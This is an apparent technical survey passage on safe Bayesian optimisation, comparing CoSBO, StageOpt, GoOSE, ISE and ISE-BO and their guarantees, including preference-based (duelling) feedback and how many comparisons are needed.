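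Borrowed readings have less weight than the new antenna's own. Each reading has a context value, which is 1 for the new antenna's data and the correlation coefficient between the two antennas for borrowed data. The kernel treats readings with different context values as less closely related. In one example, borrowed readings for beam width let the search start with three separate safe regions, so it could explore areas it might never have reached from a single seed.

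The researchers simulated 15 networks, from five city maps and three traffic levels, with ten starting points each and 60 trials per run. For tilt, CoSBO reached the best value about seven trials earlier than SafeOpt-MC, which would save about a week on a live network where one trial can take a day. For beam width, the two methods' results largely overlapped. When the researchers borrowed data from the least similar antenna, with average correlations of 0.15 for tilt and 0.39 for beam width, CoSBO did about as well as SafeOpt-MC, which used no borrowed data.

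That last result concerns speed, though. The comparison tracks the best value found after each trial, so it doesn't show whether misleading data caused more unsafe trials. The researchers also scaled the simulation data using each function's true minimum and maximum, which they wouldn't know in a live network.

In the worked example from the previous section, the reading of 0.8 could instead come from another antenna. That reading alone certifies the same setting on the new antenna if the kernel puts the correlation between the two contexts at 0.93 or more. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 1 over the context value, an antenna with a correlation coefficient of only 0.62 meets this threshold. The search could then try a tilt that nobody had tested on the new antenna, because of a moderate similarity in how the two antennas respond to beam width.

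A seed can be wrong in two ways, which differ in how far the error spreads. The first is that $S_0$ contains an unsafe setting. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the theorem in the 2015 paper requires every seed setting to be safe, even though the paper describes the seed as containing at least one safe setting. The search may try the unsafe setting in the first round and return to it later, because seed settings never leave the certified set, whatever the readings are. If the model's intervals are correct, however, the error doesn't spread to other settings. SafeOpt sets the lower bound at each seed setting to $h$, readings of an unsafe setting can't raise that bound, and a bound of exactly $h$ certifies no other setting.

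Borrowed readings that don't fit the new system are worse, because they shift the model's mean and standard deviation at all the settings nearby. The intervals can then miss the true function across a whole region, and every certificate in that region may be false. The guarantee holds only if the norm bound covers the old and new antennas together, as one function of setting and context, which nobody can check before the first trial. Readings from the new antenna correct the model over time, but perhaps only after an accident. The Ericsson researchers propose refusing any antenna whose correlation is below some minimum, but leave this to future work.

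## StageOpt with measured utility: expand the safe set first, then optimise

SafeOpt-MC chooses each trial by comparing the widths of utility and safety intervals, so its choices depend on the units. Suppose the utility is a gripping force and the safety function is a temperature. If one setting has a force interval 5 newtons wide and another has a temperature interval 2 degrees wide, SafeOpt-MC tries the first setting because 5 is greater than 2. If the engineer had recorded the force in kilonewtons, the first width would be 0.005 and SafeOpt-MC would try the second setting instead. Rescaling both functions first removes the units, but the engineer then has to choose the scales before knowing how much either function varies.

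StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2018, first expands the safe set using only the safety functions and then optimises the utility, so it never compares a utility width with a safety width. The split also suits problems in which utility and safety come from different tests. In a clinical trial, for example, clinicians could use the expansion stage to ask the patient only how comfortable each stimulation is, without also measuring its usefulness.

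### The expansion stage

StageOpt computes the intervals, the certified set $S_t$ and the expanders $G_t$ in the same way as SafeOpt, with a Lipschitz constant $L_i$ for each safety function $g_i$. In each round it tries the expander with the widest interval for any safety function:

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in G_t}\ \max_{i}\ w^i_t(x).$$

Here $w^i_t(x)$ is the width of the interval for $g_i$ at $x$. The utility does not affect the choice, so at this stage StageOpt tries a setting with high predicted utility only if it could also help certify other settings as safe.

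The stage ends when every expander's intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy $\epsilon$, or after a maximum length $T_0$ if the user sets one and it is reached first. StageOpt then turns to the utility. In the dial example from the previous section, with $L = 2$, a threshold of 0 and settings 0.1 apart, the interval at $x = 0$ might have shrunk to $[0.55, 0.62]$. The lower end certifies every setting within 0.275, and the upper end would certify every setting within 0.31, so more readings at $x = 0$ could add at most one setting on each side. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the stage can end without settling whether those two are safe.

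The split doesn't remove every comparison between quantities in different units. With several safety functions, the expansion stage still picks the widest interval among them and applies the same $\epsilon$ to all, so an engineer with one limit in metres and another in radians per second still has to rescale them.

### The optimisation stage

In the optimisation stage, StageOpt can use any ordinary method of Bayesian optimisation, as long as it tries only certified settings. Sui and colleagues use GP-UCB, the rule of trying the setting with the highest upper bound:

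$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in S_t}\ \mu^f_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t\,\sigma^f_{t-1}(x).$$

The superscript $f$ marks the model of the utility. A setting can have a high upper bound because its mean is high or the model's uncertainty there is large. If a trial at that setting gives a lower utility than expected, the bound drops and the search moves elsewhere.

SafeOpt makes the same decision less efficiently. Suppose three certified settings have the following utility intervals at $\beta = 2$, and none of them is an expander.

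| Setting | Mean | Standard deviation | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 to 1.0 | 1.6 |

Any of the three could still be the best, because every upper bound is at least 0.7, the highest lower bound. SafeOpt tries C, which has the widest interval, even though C is probably the worst. GP-UCB tries B. Sui and colleagues credit the GP-UCB rule for the noticeably better settings that StageOpt selected in their illustration.

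Safe-UCB applies GP-UCB to certified settings from the start, and it sometimes got stuck on a local peak in the SafeOpt tests. StageOpt runs GP-UCB only after the expansion stage ends. The certified set can still grow during the optimisation stage, but it usually doesn't.

### How long expansion takes in theory

Theorem 1 in the StageOpt paper covers the expansion stage. It makes much the same assumptions as SafeOpt's convergence theorem, applied to every safety function, and uses the confidence factor $\beta_t$ of Chowdhury and Gopalan. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe, and after $t^*$ trials the certified set contains everything the search can reach from the seed at accuracy $\epsilon$. The condition that defines $t^*$ is the same as SafeOpt's, except that $\gamma_{nt^*}$ replaces $\gamma_{t^*}$ for $n$ safety functions.

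The proof reuses SafeOpt's induction for safety and its counting argument for growth. The counting argument needs a limit on how long the intervals can stay wide while the certified set stays the same. During such a period, the width at the latest trial is no larger than the width at any earlier one. The theory of Gaussian processes limits the sum of the squared widths to $C_1\beta_t^2\gamma_t$, so after $m$ trials without growth

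$$w_t(x_t) \le \sqrt{\frac{C_1\,\beta_t^2\,\gamma_t}{m}}.$$

Once $m$ is large enough, every expander has an interval no wider than $\epsilon$. Now suppose that the search still hasn't certified some setting in the reachable region. Then there must be an uncertified setting $x$ and a certified setting $z$ with

$$g(z) - \epsilon - L\,d(z,x) \ge h.$$

The upper bound at $z$ is at least $g(z)$, so $z$ counts as an expander and its interval is no wider than $\epsilon$. Its lower bound is then at least $g(z) - \epsilon$, which is enough to certify $x$. So the set must grow at the end of every such period until it contains the whole reachable region.

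The resulting $t^*$ is enormous. Sui and colleagues ran their tests on 625 settings with a noise variance of 0.0025. If all 625 are reachable and $\epsilon = 0.1$, then $C_1 \approx 1.335$ and $t^*/(\beta^2\gamma)$ must reach

$$\frac{C_1\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\big)}{\epsilon^2} = \frac{1.335 \times 626}{0.01} \approx 83{,}550.$$

The search therefore needs about 83,550 trials for every unit of $\beta^2\gamma$. With $B = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma$ held at 10, this is about 1.3 million trials, whereas each test run had 100. A run of 100 trials would be enough only if $\beta^2\gamma$ were below 0.0012, but $\gamma$ reaches about 3.0 after a single reading.

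Much of this excess comes from how the proof counts trials. It allows a full period of trials for each setting that joins the set, and starts each new period as if the earlier readings had given no information. In practice, one reading can certify several settings at once and narrow the intervals at all nearby settings. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* likewise criticises the guarantees of all such algorithms because their constants are too loose to show which algorithm is better. Researchers therefore set the length of the expansion stage by trial and error.

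The slip about the norm also affects this theorem, which bounds the squared norm by $B$ but uses $B$ as the norm in $\beta_t$. A function with norm 0.7 therefore meets the assumption with $B = 0.49$, and the intervals are then too narrow for the proof.

### What the optimisation stage is compared with

Theorem 2 concerns the utility. It needs a norm bound for $f$ and an accuracy $\zeta$ chosen by the user. Let $Y$ be the smallest number of trials in the optimisation stage for which

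$$\frac{4\sqrt2}{\sqrt Y}\Big(B\sqrt{\gamma_Y} + \sigma\sqrt{2\gamma_Y\big(\gamma_Y+1+\log(1/\delta)\big)}\Big) \le \zeta.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least one of the $Y$ trials used a setting $\hat x$ with $f(\hat x) \ge f(x^*) - \zeta$.

Here $x^*$ is the best setting in the region that the expansion stage reached. It need not be the best safe setting in $D$, or the best one that a longer expansion stage would have reached. If expansion ends too early, the theorem still holds, but for an $x^*$ with lower utility.

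The proof rests on the shortfall of each trial, $r_t = f(x^*) - f(x_t)$, known as its regret. GP-UCB could have chosen $x^*$, so the setting it did choose has an upper bound at least as high as the one at $x^*$, which in turn is at least $f(x^*)$. The true utility of the chosen setting can't be below its own lower bound. The regret is therefore no larger than the width of one interval:

$$r_t \le 2\beta_t\,\sigma^f_{t-1}(x_t).$$

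The standard deviations over $Y$ trials add up to at most $\sqrt{4(Y+2)\gamma_Y}$, which for smooth kernels grows much more slowly than $Y$. The average regret therefore shrinks with more trials. Once it is below $\zeta$, at least one trial must have a regret below $\zeta$. The theorem doesn't identify this trial, and noisy readings may leave it unclear which one it is.

The condition on $Y$ simplifies to roughly $Y \ge 32\beta^2\gamma/\zeta^2$. With $\zeta = 0.1$, this means 3,200 trials for every unit of $\beta^2\gamma$, compared with 83,550 for expansion. The number of settings no longer appears, except through its effect on $\gamma$. So in theory, StageOpt uses nearly all its trials to map the safe region.

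*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* uses a more demanding target: the best setting anywhere in $D$ that exceeds the threshold by at least $\epsilon$. Its algorithm, SGP-UCB, also has two phases, but the first tries random settings from a large safe seed. The paper bounds the total regret over all trials, including the first phase, whereas StageOpt's theorems do not bound regret during expansion.

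Which design does better depends on the size of the seed. In the same paper's simulations, with 100 settings and 500 trials, SGP-UCB beat StageOpt when the seed was large. StageOpt did well by comparison with a medium-sized seed, and SGP-UCB did poorly with a small one. A version of SGP-UCB without the opening phase did poorly at every seed size because its certified set never grew enough.

### Tests on random functions

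Sui and colleagues tested StageOpt on a grid of $25 \times 25$ settings. They drew the utility from a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, along with either one safety function or three with length scales of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The safety functions had a tenth of the utility's amplitude, and comparing raw widths goes wrong when amplitudes differ like this.

Each threshold was half a standard deviation above the mean of its safety function. On average, that makes about 31% of the settings safe with one safety function but only about 3%, or some 18 settings, with three independent ones, which left little room to explore. Each safe seed had to be more than one standard deviation above the mean.

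For each case, Sui and colleagues drew 30 combinations of functions and started from 10 random seeds in each, with 100 trials per run. They ended the expansion stage when the certified set had not grown for 10 trials, and after 80 trials at the latest, instead of using the rule with $\epsilon$.

StageOpt's certified set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt reached the best setting sooner, but the differences were modest. The two performed similarly with one safety function, and their certified sets grew in much the same way over the first 40 trials in every case. In the optimisation stage, GP-UCB did no better than two other common rules, expected improvement and maximum probability of improvement. Sui and colleagues attribute this to how quickly StageOpt found the reachable region in most runs.

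These results don't isolate the effect of having two stages. The optimisation stage also uses a different rule from SafeOpt's, and the table above shows that this alone can save trials. Sui and colleagues also don't mention rescaling, and if SafeOpt compared raw widths in these runs, the utility's larger amplitude would have skewed its choices.

Sui and colleagues also ran constrained expected improvement, a 2014 method that allows unsafe trials. Expected improvement scores a setting by how much a trial there is expected to improve on the best value so far. The constrained version also accounts for the probability that the setting is safe. Its safety check covers one trial at a time, so the team divided the allowed failure probability of $\delta = 0.1$ by the $T = 100$ trials. Each setting then had to be safe with probability at least 0.999. For a normally distributed value, this requires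 a mean at least about 3.1 standard deviations above the threshold. Under this rule, the method explored too cautiously and missed the best setting.

This comparison may have been uneven. The paper doesn't give the value of $\beta$ that StageOpt and SafeOpt used, but its illustration of the two algorithms shows intervals of two standard deviations. At that width, a setting can pass with a 2.3% probability of being unsafe, 23 times the limit for constrained expected improvement. The difference in results may therefore be due as much to the strictness of the safety check as to how the methods chose their trials.

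### Certifying only what the optimiser asks for

A full expansion stage gathers information about the safety of settings that nobody would want to use. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) give this as their main objection to both SafeOpt and StageOpt in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. Suppose the best setting is well inside the certified set, and the utility model already rules out anything better beyond the edge. StageOpt still tests the edge until its intervals there are narrow. On a dial the edge has only two settings, but the edge of a certified square of $20 \times 20$ settings has 76.

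GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) reverses StageOpt's order. An ordinary optimiser such as GP-UCB first proposes a setting, whether or not it is certified safe. GoOSE then runs safety trials only to find out whether that setting is safe.

To do this it keeps two sets. The pessimistic set contains the settings that are safe even if the safety function is as low as the intervals allow. The optimistic set contains those that the search might still be able to certify if the function is as high as the intervals allow. One step of the pessimistic calculation is SafeOpt's certification rule, and one step of the optimistic calculation is

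$$o_t(S) = \{x \in D : \text{some } z \in S \text{ has } u_t(z) - L\,d(x,z) - \epsilon \ge h\}.$$

SafeOpt and StageOpt take one step of the pessimistic calculation per trial, so they may need several trials to fully exploit a single informative reading. GoOSE repeats each step until nothing new appears, which lets it exploit the reading at once.

The optimiser may propose any setting in the optimistic set. If the proposal is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE lets the optimiser measure its utility. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertified settings by how much certifying them would help it reach the proposal. It picks the highest-ranked one that a reading at some certified setting might certify. Of the certified settings where a reading might do this, it tries the one with the widest interval. It repeats these steps until the proposal is certified or drops out of the optimistic set. If the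 proposal drops out, the optimiser has to propose something else.

On the dial with $L = 2$, suppose the search has certified every setting from −0.3 to 0.3 and the optimiser proposes 0.6. StageOpt might test either end. GoOSE tests 0.3, because a reading at −0.3 would not help it reach 0.6. If the upper bound at 0.3 falls to 0.2, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ the optimistic calculation extends only $(0.2 - 0.05)/2 = 0.075$ further, which is less than the distance to the next setting. Unless the calculation from another certified setting reaches past 0.3, GoOSE drops the proposal at 0.6 and every other setting above 0.3.

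GoOSE's guarantee has the same form as Theorem 1 of StageOpt. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe, and the number of safety trials needed to explore the whole reachable region grows with the size of that region divided by $\epsilon^2$. GoOSE therefore saves no safety trials in the worst case, but it needs that many only if the optimiser keeps proposing settings that require them. Turchetta and colleagues also show that an optimiser whose choices depend only on its data will measure the same settings as if it had known a suitable safe region from the start. Any convergence guarantee it has for that region therefore still holds, apart from the additional safety trials.

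They compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one parameter and 10 of two parameters, with $\beta$ fixed at 3. GoOSE's average regret fell faster in both cases, and its advantage was greater with two parameters, where more of the edge of the safe set is irrelevant.

The tests favoured GoOSE in two respects. Average regret counts every trial, so it penalises StageOpt throughout its expansion stage, even though StageOpt is meant only to find a good setting by the end. Turchetta and colleagues also used the same function for utility and safety. Settings near the safety threshold then have low utility by definition, so most trials at the edge look wasteful. The result might have been different with separate functions on different scales, which is the case Sui and colleagues designed StageOpt for.

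Knowing the goal can reduce the number of measurements needed. In a simulation using terrain from 16 real sites, a Mars rover had to find a path to a given location without crossing steep slopes. GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements to find a path as an earlier method that explores the safe area without a goal.

### Measuring information instead of width

GoOSE still uses interval width to choose among the certified settings that could help. A wide interval means the prediction at that setting is uncertain, but a reading there may reveal little about its uncertified neighbours. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) introduced the alternative mentioned in the previous section, which does not use $L$ and chooses trials by how much they would reveal about the safety of other settings.

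For any setting $z$, the model gives a probability $p$ that $z$ is unsafe. The uncertainty about this yes-or-no question is its entropy,

$$H(z) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

It is highest, at 0.69, when $p$ is one half, and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. A reading at a certified setting $x$ changes the model at $z$ and so changes the entropy there. The information that $x$ gives about $z$ is the entropy now minus the entropy expected after the reading:

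$$I(x;z) = H(z) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(z) \text{ after a reading at } x\big].$$

Their method, ISE (Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration), tries the certified setting $x$ for which the best choice of $z$ makes $I(x;z)$ largest.

The expected entropy has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a close approximation. With a threshold of zero it is

$$H(z) \approx \ln 2\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\pi\ln 2}\,\frac{\mu(z)^2}{\sigma(z)^2}\right).$$

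If the mean at $z$ is one standard deviation above the threshold, the exact entropy is 0.4375 and the approximation gives 0.4379. At two standard deviations, the values are 0.109 and 0.110. With the approximation, the expected entropy has a formula that a computer can evaluate directly, so the method can search over continuous settings instead of a grid. However, each trial requires a harder calculation because the method has to search over $x$ and $z$ together.

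Bottero and colleagues compared ISE with StageOpt's expansion stage on 100 random functions of two dials. After the same number of trials, ISE had certified at least as many settings as the best version of StageOpt, whose performance depended heavily on the constant $L$. ISE did only about as well as the practical expander rule of Berkenkamp and colleagues, which also avoids $L$, so much of ISE's advantage over StageOpt may come from not needing it.

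A simple safety function, $e^{-x} + 0.05$ with a threshold of zero, shows why $L$ is hard to set. It is far above the threshold on the left and falls towards 0.05 on the right. If $L$ is too low, nearly every setting counts as an expander, and StageOpt wastes trials on the left, where every setting is clearly safe. If $L$ is too high, no setting on the right counts as an expander, and the search ends early.

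ISE also accounts for how noisy a reading is. In tests with nine and ten dials, one half of the space gave noisier readings than the other. StageOpt-like methods ignore noise when they choose a trial, and stayed stuck near the seed for longer than ISE did. All of these tests used $\beta = 2$, so the guarantee for a whole run doesn't apply to them.

The 2022 paper's convergence result is fairly weak. If the certified set ever stops growing, ISE eventually learns the safety function throughout that set to any accuracy, but the theorem doesn't show that the set will by then contain everything reachable. The 2024 paper by Bottero and colleagues proves this for finite sets of settings, although the method also works on continuous ones. Its bound on the number of trials is again far too large for practical use. The bound grows exponentially as $\epsilon$ shrinks, whereas StageOpt's grows roughly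 with $1/\epsilon^2$.

The same paper turns ISE into a full optimiser, ISE-BO, by adding a second score. The new score, max-value entropy search, measures how much a reading would reveal about the highest utility available. In each round, ISE-BO tries the certified setting with the highest value of either score:

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_{x \in S_t}\ \max\{\alpha_{\text{safety}}(x),\ \alpha_{\text{utility}}(x)\}.$$

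ISE-BO goes back to choosing between safety and utility in every round, which StageOpt was meant to avoid, but it compares amounts of information, so recording the force in kilonewtons would not change either side. Bottero and colleagues still say the comparison works best when utility and safety have the same scale. The rule also gives equal weight to information about the safety of every setting, whether or not that setting could be the best, so ISE-BO can run trials on irrelevant parts of the safe set's edge, just as StageOpt does.

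On 50 random functions of two parameters, ISE-BO did about as well as SafeOpt. A version without the safety score also did about as well when utility and safety were the same function, but did very poorly when they were independent. With a single function, points at the edge of the certified set often look promising for utility, so searching for high utility also expands the set. With separate functions, the search can't rely on this overlap. It therefore needs some steps aimed at expansion, even if it doesn't need a complete expansion stage.

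The difference between the methods was clearer on a function with a bottleneck. Starting from $x = 0$, the search could reach the best setting only by crossing a stretch up to $x = 2.3$ where the function stayed just above the threshold. ISE-BO first explored a lower peak on the other side of the starting point, then crossed the bottleneck. SafeOpt took longer when its Lipschitz constant was too low or too high.

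A bottleneck can also make StageOpt stop expanding too early under the rule used in its own tests, which ended expansion after 10 trials without growth. With $\beta = 2$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.05, it takes about 25 readings at one setting to establish that it is safe by a margin of 0.02. If the safe set can't grow during those readings, the rule ends expansion before they are complete, and the optimisation stage then searches the wrong side of the bottleneck.

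### When separate stages still make sense

A full expansion stage is hard to justify if trials are scarce and each one measures both utility and safety. It makes more sense when the two measurements need different equipment or sessions. SafeOpt-MC and ISE-BO take both measurements in every trial. GoOSE takes them separately but switches back and forth between them, so both tests must be available throughout. With StageOpt, a clinic could finish all the comfort tests before setting up the first gripping test.

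A map of the safe region may also be useful in itself. An engineer who has certified a range of controller gains can later tune the machine for speed and then for energy use without repeating the expansion stage, if the safety function stays the same.

Expansion also wastes fewer evaluations when the best settings tend to lie near the safety limit. In the quadrotor experiments, more aggressive controllers followed the target more closely until they became dangerous, so the edge of the safe region was a sensible place to search. GoOSE would have had to certify many of the same settings, because the optimiser would have selected them.

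Finally, utility feedback may be comparative, as when a patient reports only which of two stimulations was better. These answers have no natural scale that can be compared with a measured safety function. StageOpt's expansion stage can stay the same because it never uses the utility.

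## StageOpt with comparisons: utility from preferences, safety from measurements

An appendix to the StageOpt paper adapts the algorithm to patients who can only compare settings. When Sui and colleagues wrote it, they knew of no other algorithm for safe Bayesian optimisation with duels. Each trial still gives noisy measurements of the safety functions, but for the utility, the patient reports only whether the current setting $x_t$ was better than the previous one, $x_{t-1}$.

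Every trial except the first and last is used in two comparisons, one with the setting before it and one with the setting after it, so 100 trials give 99 comparisons. *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same pairing and explains when it saves effort. For example, someone judging the temperature of a room has to sit in it for a while, but can compare it with the previous temperature from memory. Running fresh trials of both settings for each comparison would take twice as long.

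The printed pseudocode for duels, Algorithm 2, seems to contain a mistake. In Algorithm 1, the version for measured utility, the search tries expanders until their intervals are narrow enough and then switches to GP-UCB. Algorithm 2 reverses these two branches. Implemented as printed, it would start with GP-UCB on the certified settings, which is the Safe-UCB rule that sometimes got stuck in the SafeOpt tests. It would try expanders only once their intervals were too narrow for further readings to add much. If no expanders were left, it would have to pick a setting from an empty set.

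The paper does not explain such a reversal. It would not make any trial unsafe, because both branches choose from the certified set, but the search could lose its guarantee of reaching the whole reachable safe region. An implementation should follow the order in Algorithm 1.

### Fitting a utility to wins and losses

GP-UCB needs a mean and a standard deviation for the utility at every setting, and the appendix does not explain how to get them from duels. The simplest approach, treating each answer as a reading of 0 or 1 at $x_t$ and applying the usual formulas, has the drawback that the average reading depends on the opponent. Under the logit link, a setting with utility 1 wins 73% of its duels against a setting with utility 0 and 27% against one with utility 2.

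A pairwise Gaussian process avoids this by modelling the difference $\Delta(x,x') = f(x) - f(x')$. If $f$ has the kernel $k$, the covariance between the differences $\Delta(a,b)$ and $\Delta(c,d)$ is

$$k(a,c) - k(a,d) - k(b,c) + k(b,d).$$

The model then needs the probability of each answer given the difference. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues note in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) that the logit link arises if the person's impression of each setting has Gumbel noise. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\tau$, the same reasoning gives the probit link, $\Phi\big(\Delta(x,x')/(\sqrt2\,\tau)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

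With either link, the updated model is no longer Gaussian and has no exact formula. Kayal and colleagues take as their estimate the function that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \Pr(\text{answer } i \mid \Delta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2.$$

The first term is small if the function makes the observed answers likely, and the second penalises complexity. With $\lambda = 1$, the minimiser is also the peak of the pairwise Gaussian process's posterior. The Laplace approximation, a common next step, centres a normal distribution on this peak and matches the posterior's curvature there. Under the logit link, each duel then reduces the model's uncertainty as much as a numerical measurement of the utility difference with noise variance $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the fitted probability of a win. This variance is 4 for an even match and about 22 if the utilities differ by 3, so one-sided duels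 give little information about the size of the difference.

With the kernel from the earlier one-dial example (length scale 0.4, prior variance 1), if $x = 0.2$ wins a single duel against $x = 0$, the estimated difference moves from 0 to 0.11, and its standard deviation falls only from 0.48 to 0.47. In the earlier example, one numerical reading cut the standard deviation at the tried setting from 1 to 0.05.

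GP-UCB works badly with this model. Suppose the certified set contains only 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is fixed at 2. After the duel, the upper bounds are 1.94, 2.00 and 2.05, so GP-UCB chooses 0.2 again and duels it against itself. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) notes that such a self-duel is a fair coin flip and carries no information. The model therefore stays the same, and GP-UCB keeps choosing 0.2. It would try another setting only if $\beta$ exceeded about 34. A setting no better than its opponent has a 50% chance of winning the one duel that leads to this.

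POP-BO, the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, avoids this problem even though it also pairs each setting with the previous one. It chooses the setting with the largest plausible advantage over the previous one, $f(x) - f(x_{t-1})$. Repeating the previous setting has an advantage of exactly zero, so POP-BO repeats it only if no other setting could be better. In the example, such a rule would compare the previous setting with $x = 0$ again.

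For rounds in which several settings can be tried, Sui and colleagues suggest an alternative, KernelSelfSparring, which the same four researchers published in 2017. It draws several random functions from the model, finds the best setting under each, and compares these settings in duels. The method often picks settings that are likely to be the best. Independent draws tend to produce different settings until one is almost certainly the best under the model, so a setting is rarely compared with itself early on.

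### Why safety still needs an anchor

The safety functions still use numerical measurements because comparisons do not show whether a setting is above a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0, the seed has a safety value of 0.5 and a new setting has 0.3. Under the logit link, a person asked which felt safer would choose the new setting in 45% of duels. If both values were 0.4 lower, the seed would still be safe at 0.1 and the new setting would be unsafe at −0.1, but the person would still choose the new setting in 45% of duels.

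A search that receives only these answers therefore behaves the same way in both cases. If its probability of trying the new setting is at most $\delta$ when that setting is unsafe, that probability is also at most $\delta$ when the setting is safe, however many duels it runs.

A Gaussian process can hide the problem. With a prior mean of zero, the model assumes that safety values average near zero. If there are 25 nearly unrelated settings and duels have revealed all the differences exactly, the model's standard deviation at each setting is only 0.2. With $\beta = 2$, it would certify any setting more than 0.4 above the average. That certificate depends entirely on the average being near zero, which no duel has tested.

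If a person reliably judges $x$ to be at least as safe as a seed setting, then $x$ is safe, because the seed is. If the seed is far above the threshold, this test is too strict, since it rejects safe settings that fall between the two. With a reference setting $r$ known to sit exactly at the threshold, $g(x) \ge h$ would be equivalent to $g(x) \ge g(r)$, which duels could test. This is an inference from the link function, and Sui and colleagues do not propose it. The search would also need at least one other safe setting to start with, because duelling $r$ against itself reveals nothing. In medicine, the reference would be a barely tolerable stimulation that the patient had to endure repeatedly. A direct report that a trial was acceptable, as in some work on robots, is a simpler way to relate feedback to the threshold.

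Deb and colleagues deal with the missing utility level by changing the constraint. They compare the search with a trusted baseline, such as an existing system's recommendations, and score each item by its probability of beating the best one available, which depends only on differences in utility. The total score of the better item in each pair must stay above a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the baseline's total. They also show that a standard test for numerical rewards can perform badly with duels even when the baseline's utilities are known exactly, because the utility level of everything else can remain uncertain.

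That constraint suits a recommender but would not protect a patient. Only the better item in a pair determines the score, so a pair may include a harmful setting if the other one is good. The constraint also applies to the average over rounds, so good rounds can offset bad ones. If the baseline's utility is 1 below the best, its score is 0.27, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the search must average at least 0.24. A round that includes the best item scores 0.5, so both items in a later round can be terrible without bringing the average below 0.24.

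### How many duels it takes

Suppose setting A has a utility 0.5 higher than setting B. Under the logit link, A wins each duel with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.62$. After $n$ independent duels, a 95% interval around the observed win rate extends about $1.96\sqrt{0.62 \times 0.38/n}$ to each side. If the observed rate equals the true one, the interval excludes a tie once

$$n > \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.235}{0.1225^2} \approx 60.$$

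The number rises steeply as the gap shrinks:

| Utility gap | Probability that the better setting wins | Duels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 60 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,500 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because the observed win rate falls below the true one about half the time. As a result, 60 duels are enough in only about half of all attempts, and an 80% chance of success requires about 125 duels. With StageOpt's pairing, the search could get 60 duels from 61 trials by alternating between A and B. It does not need that many duels for every pair of settings, because the kernel shares information among neighbouring settings.

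Telling A from B can take far fewer measurements than comparisons. With a sensor whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, as in StageOpt's simulations, one reading of A and one of B would differ by about seven standard deviations.

So many comparisons are needed mainly because human judgement is noisy, though, and reducing the answer to a yes or no adds little to the number. The logit link corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8 in the perceived difference. If the person could report that noisy difference as a number, it would still take about 50 reports to exclude a tie. So when only a person can judge utility, asking for a preference instead of a number loses little information.

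### StageOpt's simulated duels

Sui and colleagues tested the duelling version in the same simulations they used for measured utility, with one safety function. They report that StageOpt did at least as well as SafeOpt in both the size of the certified set and the best utility reached. Safety readings were still numerical, so the result for the certified set mostly repeats what the tests with measured utility had already shown.

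The utility result is harder to interpret because the score does not show whether the search could have recommended a good setting at the end. The score was the highest true utility among all the settings tried so far. Numerical measurements would usually identify that setting, but duels may not, and an excellent setting counts fully towards the score even if it then loses its duels by chance. Expansion could also take up to 80 of the 100 trials, leaving as few as 20 for optimisation. The search collects comparisons during expansion too, but it chooses those settings for what they reveal about safety.

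For the final setting, Xu and colleagues propose choosing the trial whose duel had the least uncertain utility difference under the model, and they prove that this choice approaches the best setting. The proof relies on how POP-BO selects its trials, so the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to StageOpt. In their simulations, choosing the setting with the highest fitted utility gave good results sooner.

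### What has a proof

Replacing the utility readings with duels affects the two theorems for StageOpt with measured utility differently. Theorem 1, which covers safety and expansion, still holds if the branches are in the right order, because it depends only on the safety readings, which are still numbers.

Theorem 2, on the quality of the best setting tried, does not carry over to the duelling version. Its proof uses Chowdhury and Gopalan's intervals, which require each reading to equal $f(x_t)$ plus zero-mean noise. The average answer in a duel depends on two settings and passes through the link function. Sui and colleagues offer no replacement theorem, so the paper's guarantee for the duelling version covers which settings are safe to try, but not whether the search finds a good one.

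Later work fills much of this gap for problems without safety constraints. Performance is usually measured by the regret of a duel, the average shortfall of its two settings from the best one. The average duel improves only if total regret over $T$ duels grows more slowly than $T$. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) and all the methods below assume that the utility has a known kernel and a bounded RKHS norm.

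POP-BO keeps every function that satisfies the norm bound and makes the observed answers nearly as likely as the best-fitting function does. It uses these functions to calculate the largest plausible advantage of each setting. Xu and colleagues proved the first bound on total regret over both settings of each duel for a continuous range of settings. They criticise earlier kernel-based work on duels, including a 2017 paper by Sui and colleagues, because its bound can grow without limit as the number of settings increases.

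Kayal and colleagues obtained a stronger bound with MR-LPF, which works in rounds. For each duel, it picks the two remaining settings whose difference is most uncertain. These choices don't depend on the answers from the current round, so much narrower intervals are valid. At the end of the round, it drops any setting that is very unlikely to be the best. A run of 100 duels would have rounds of 10, 32 and 57 duels, with one left over.

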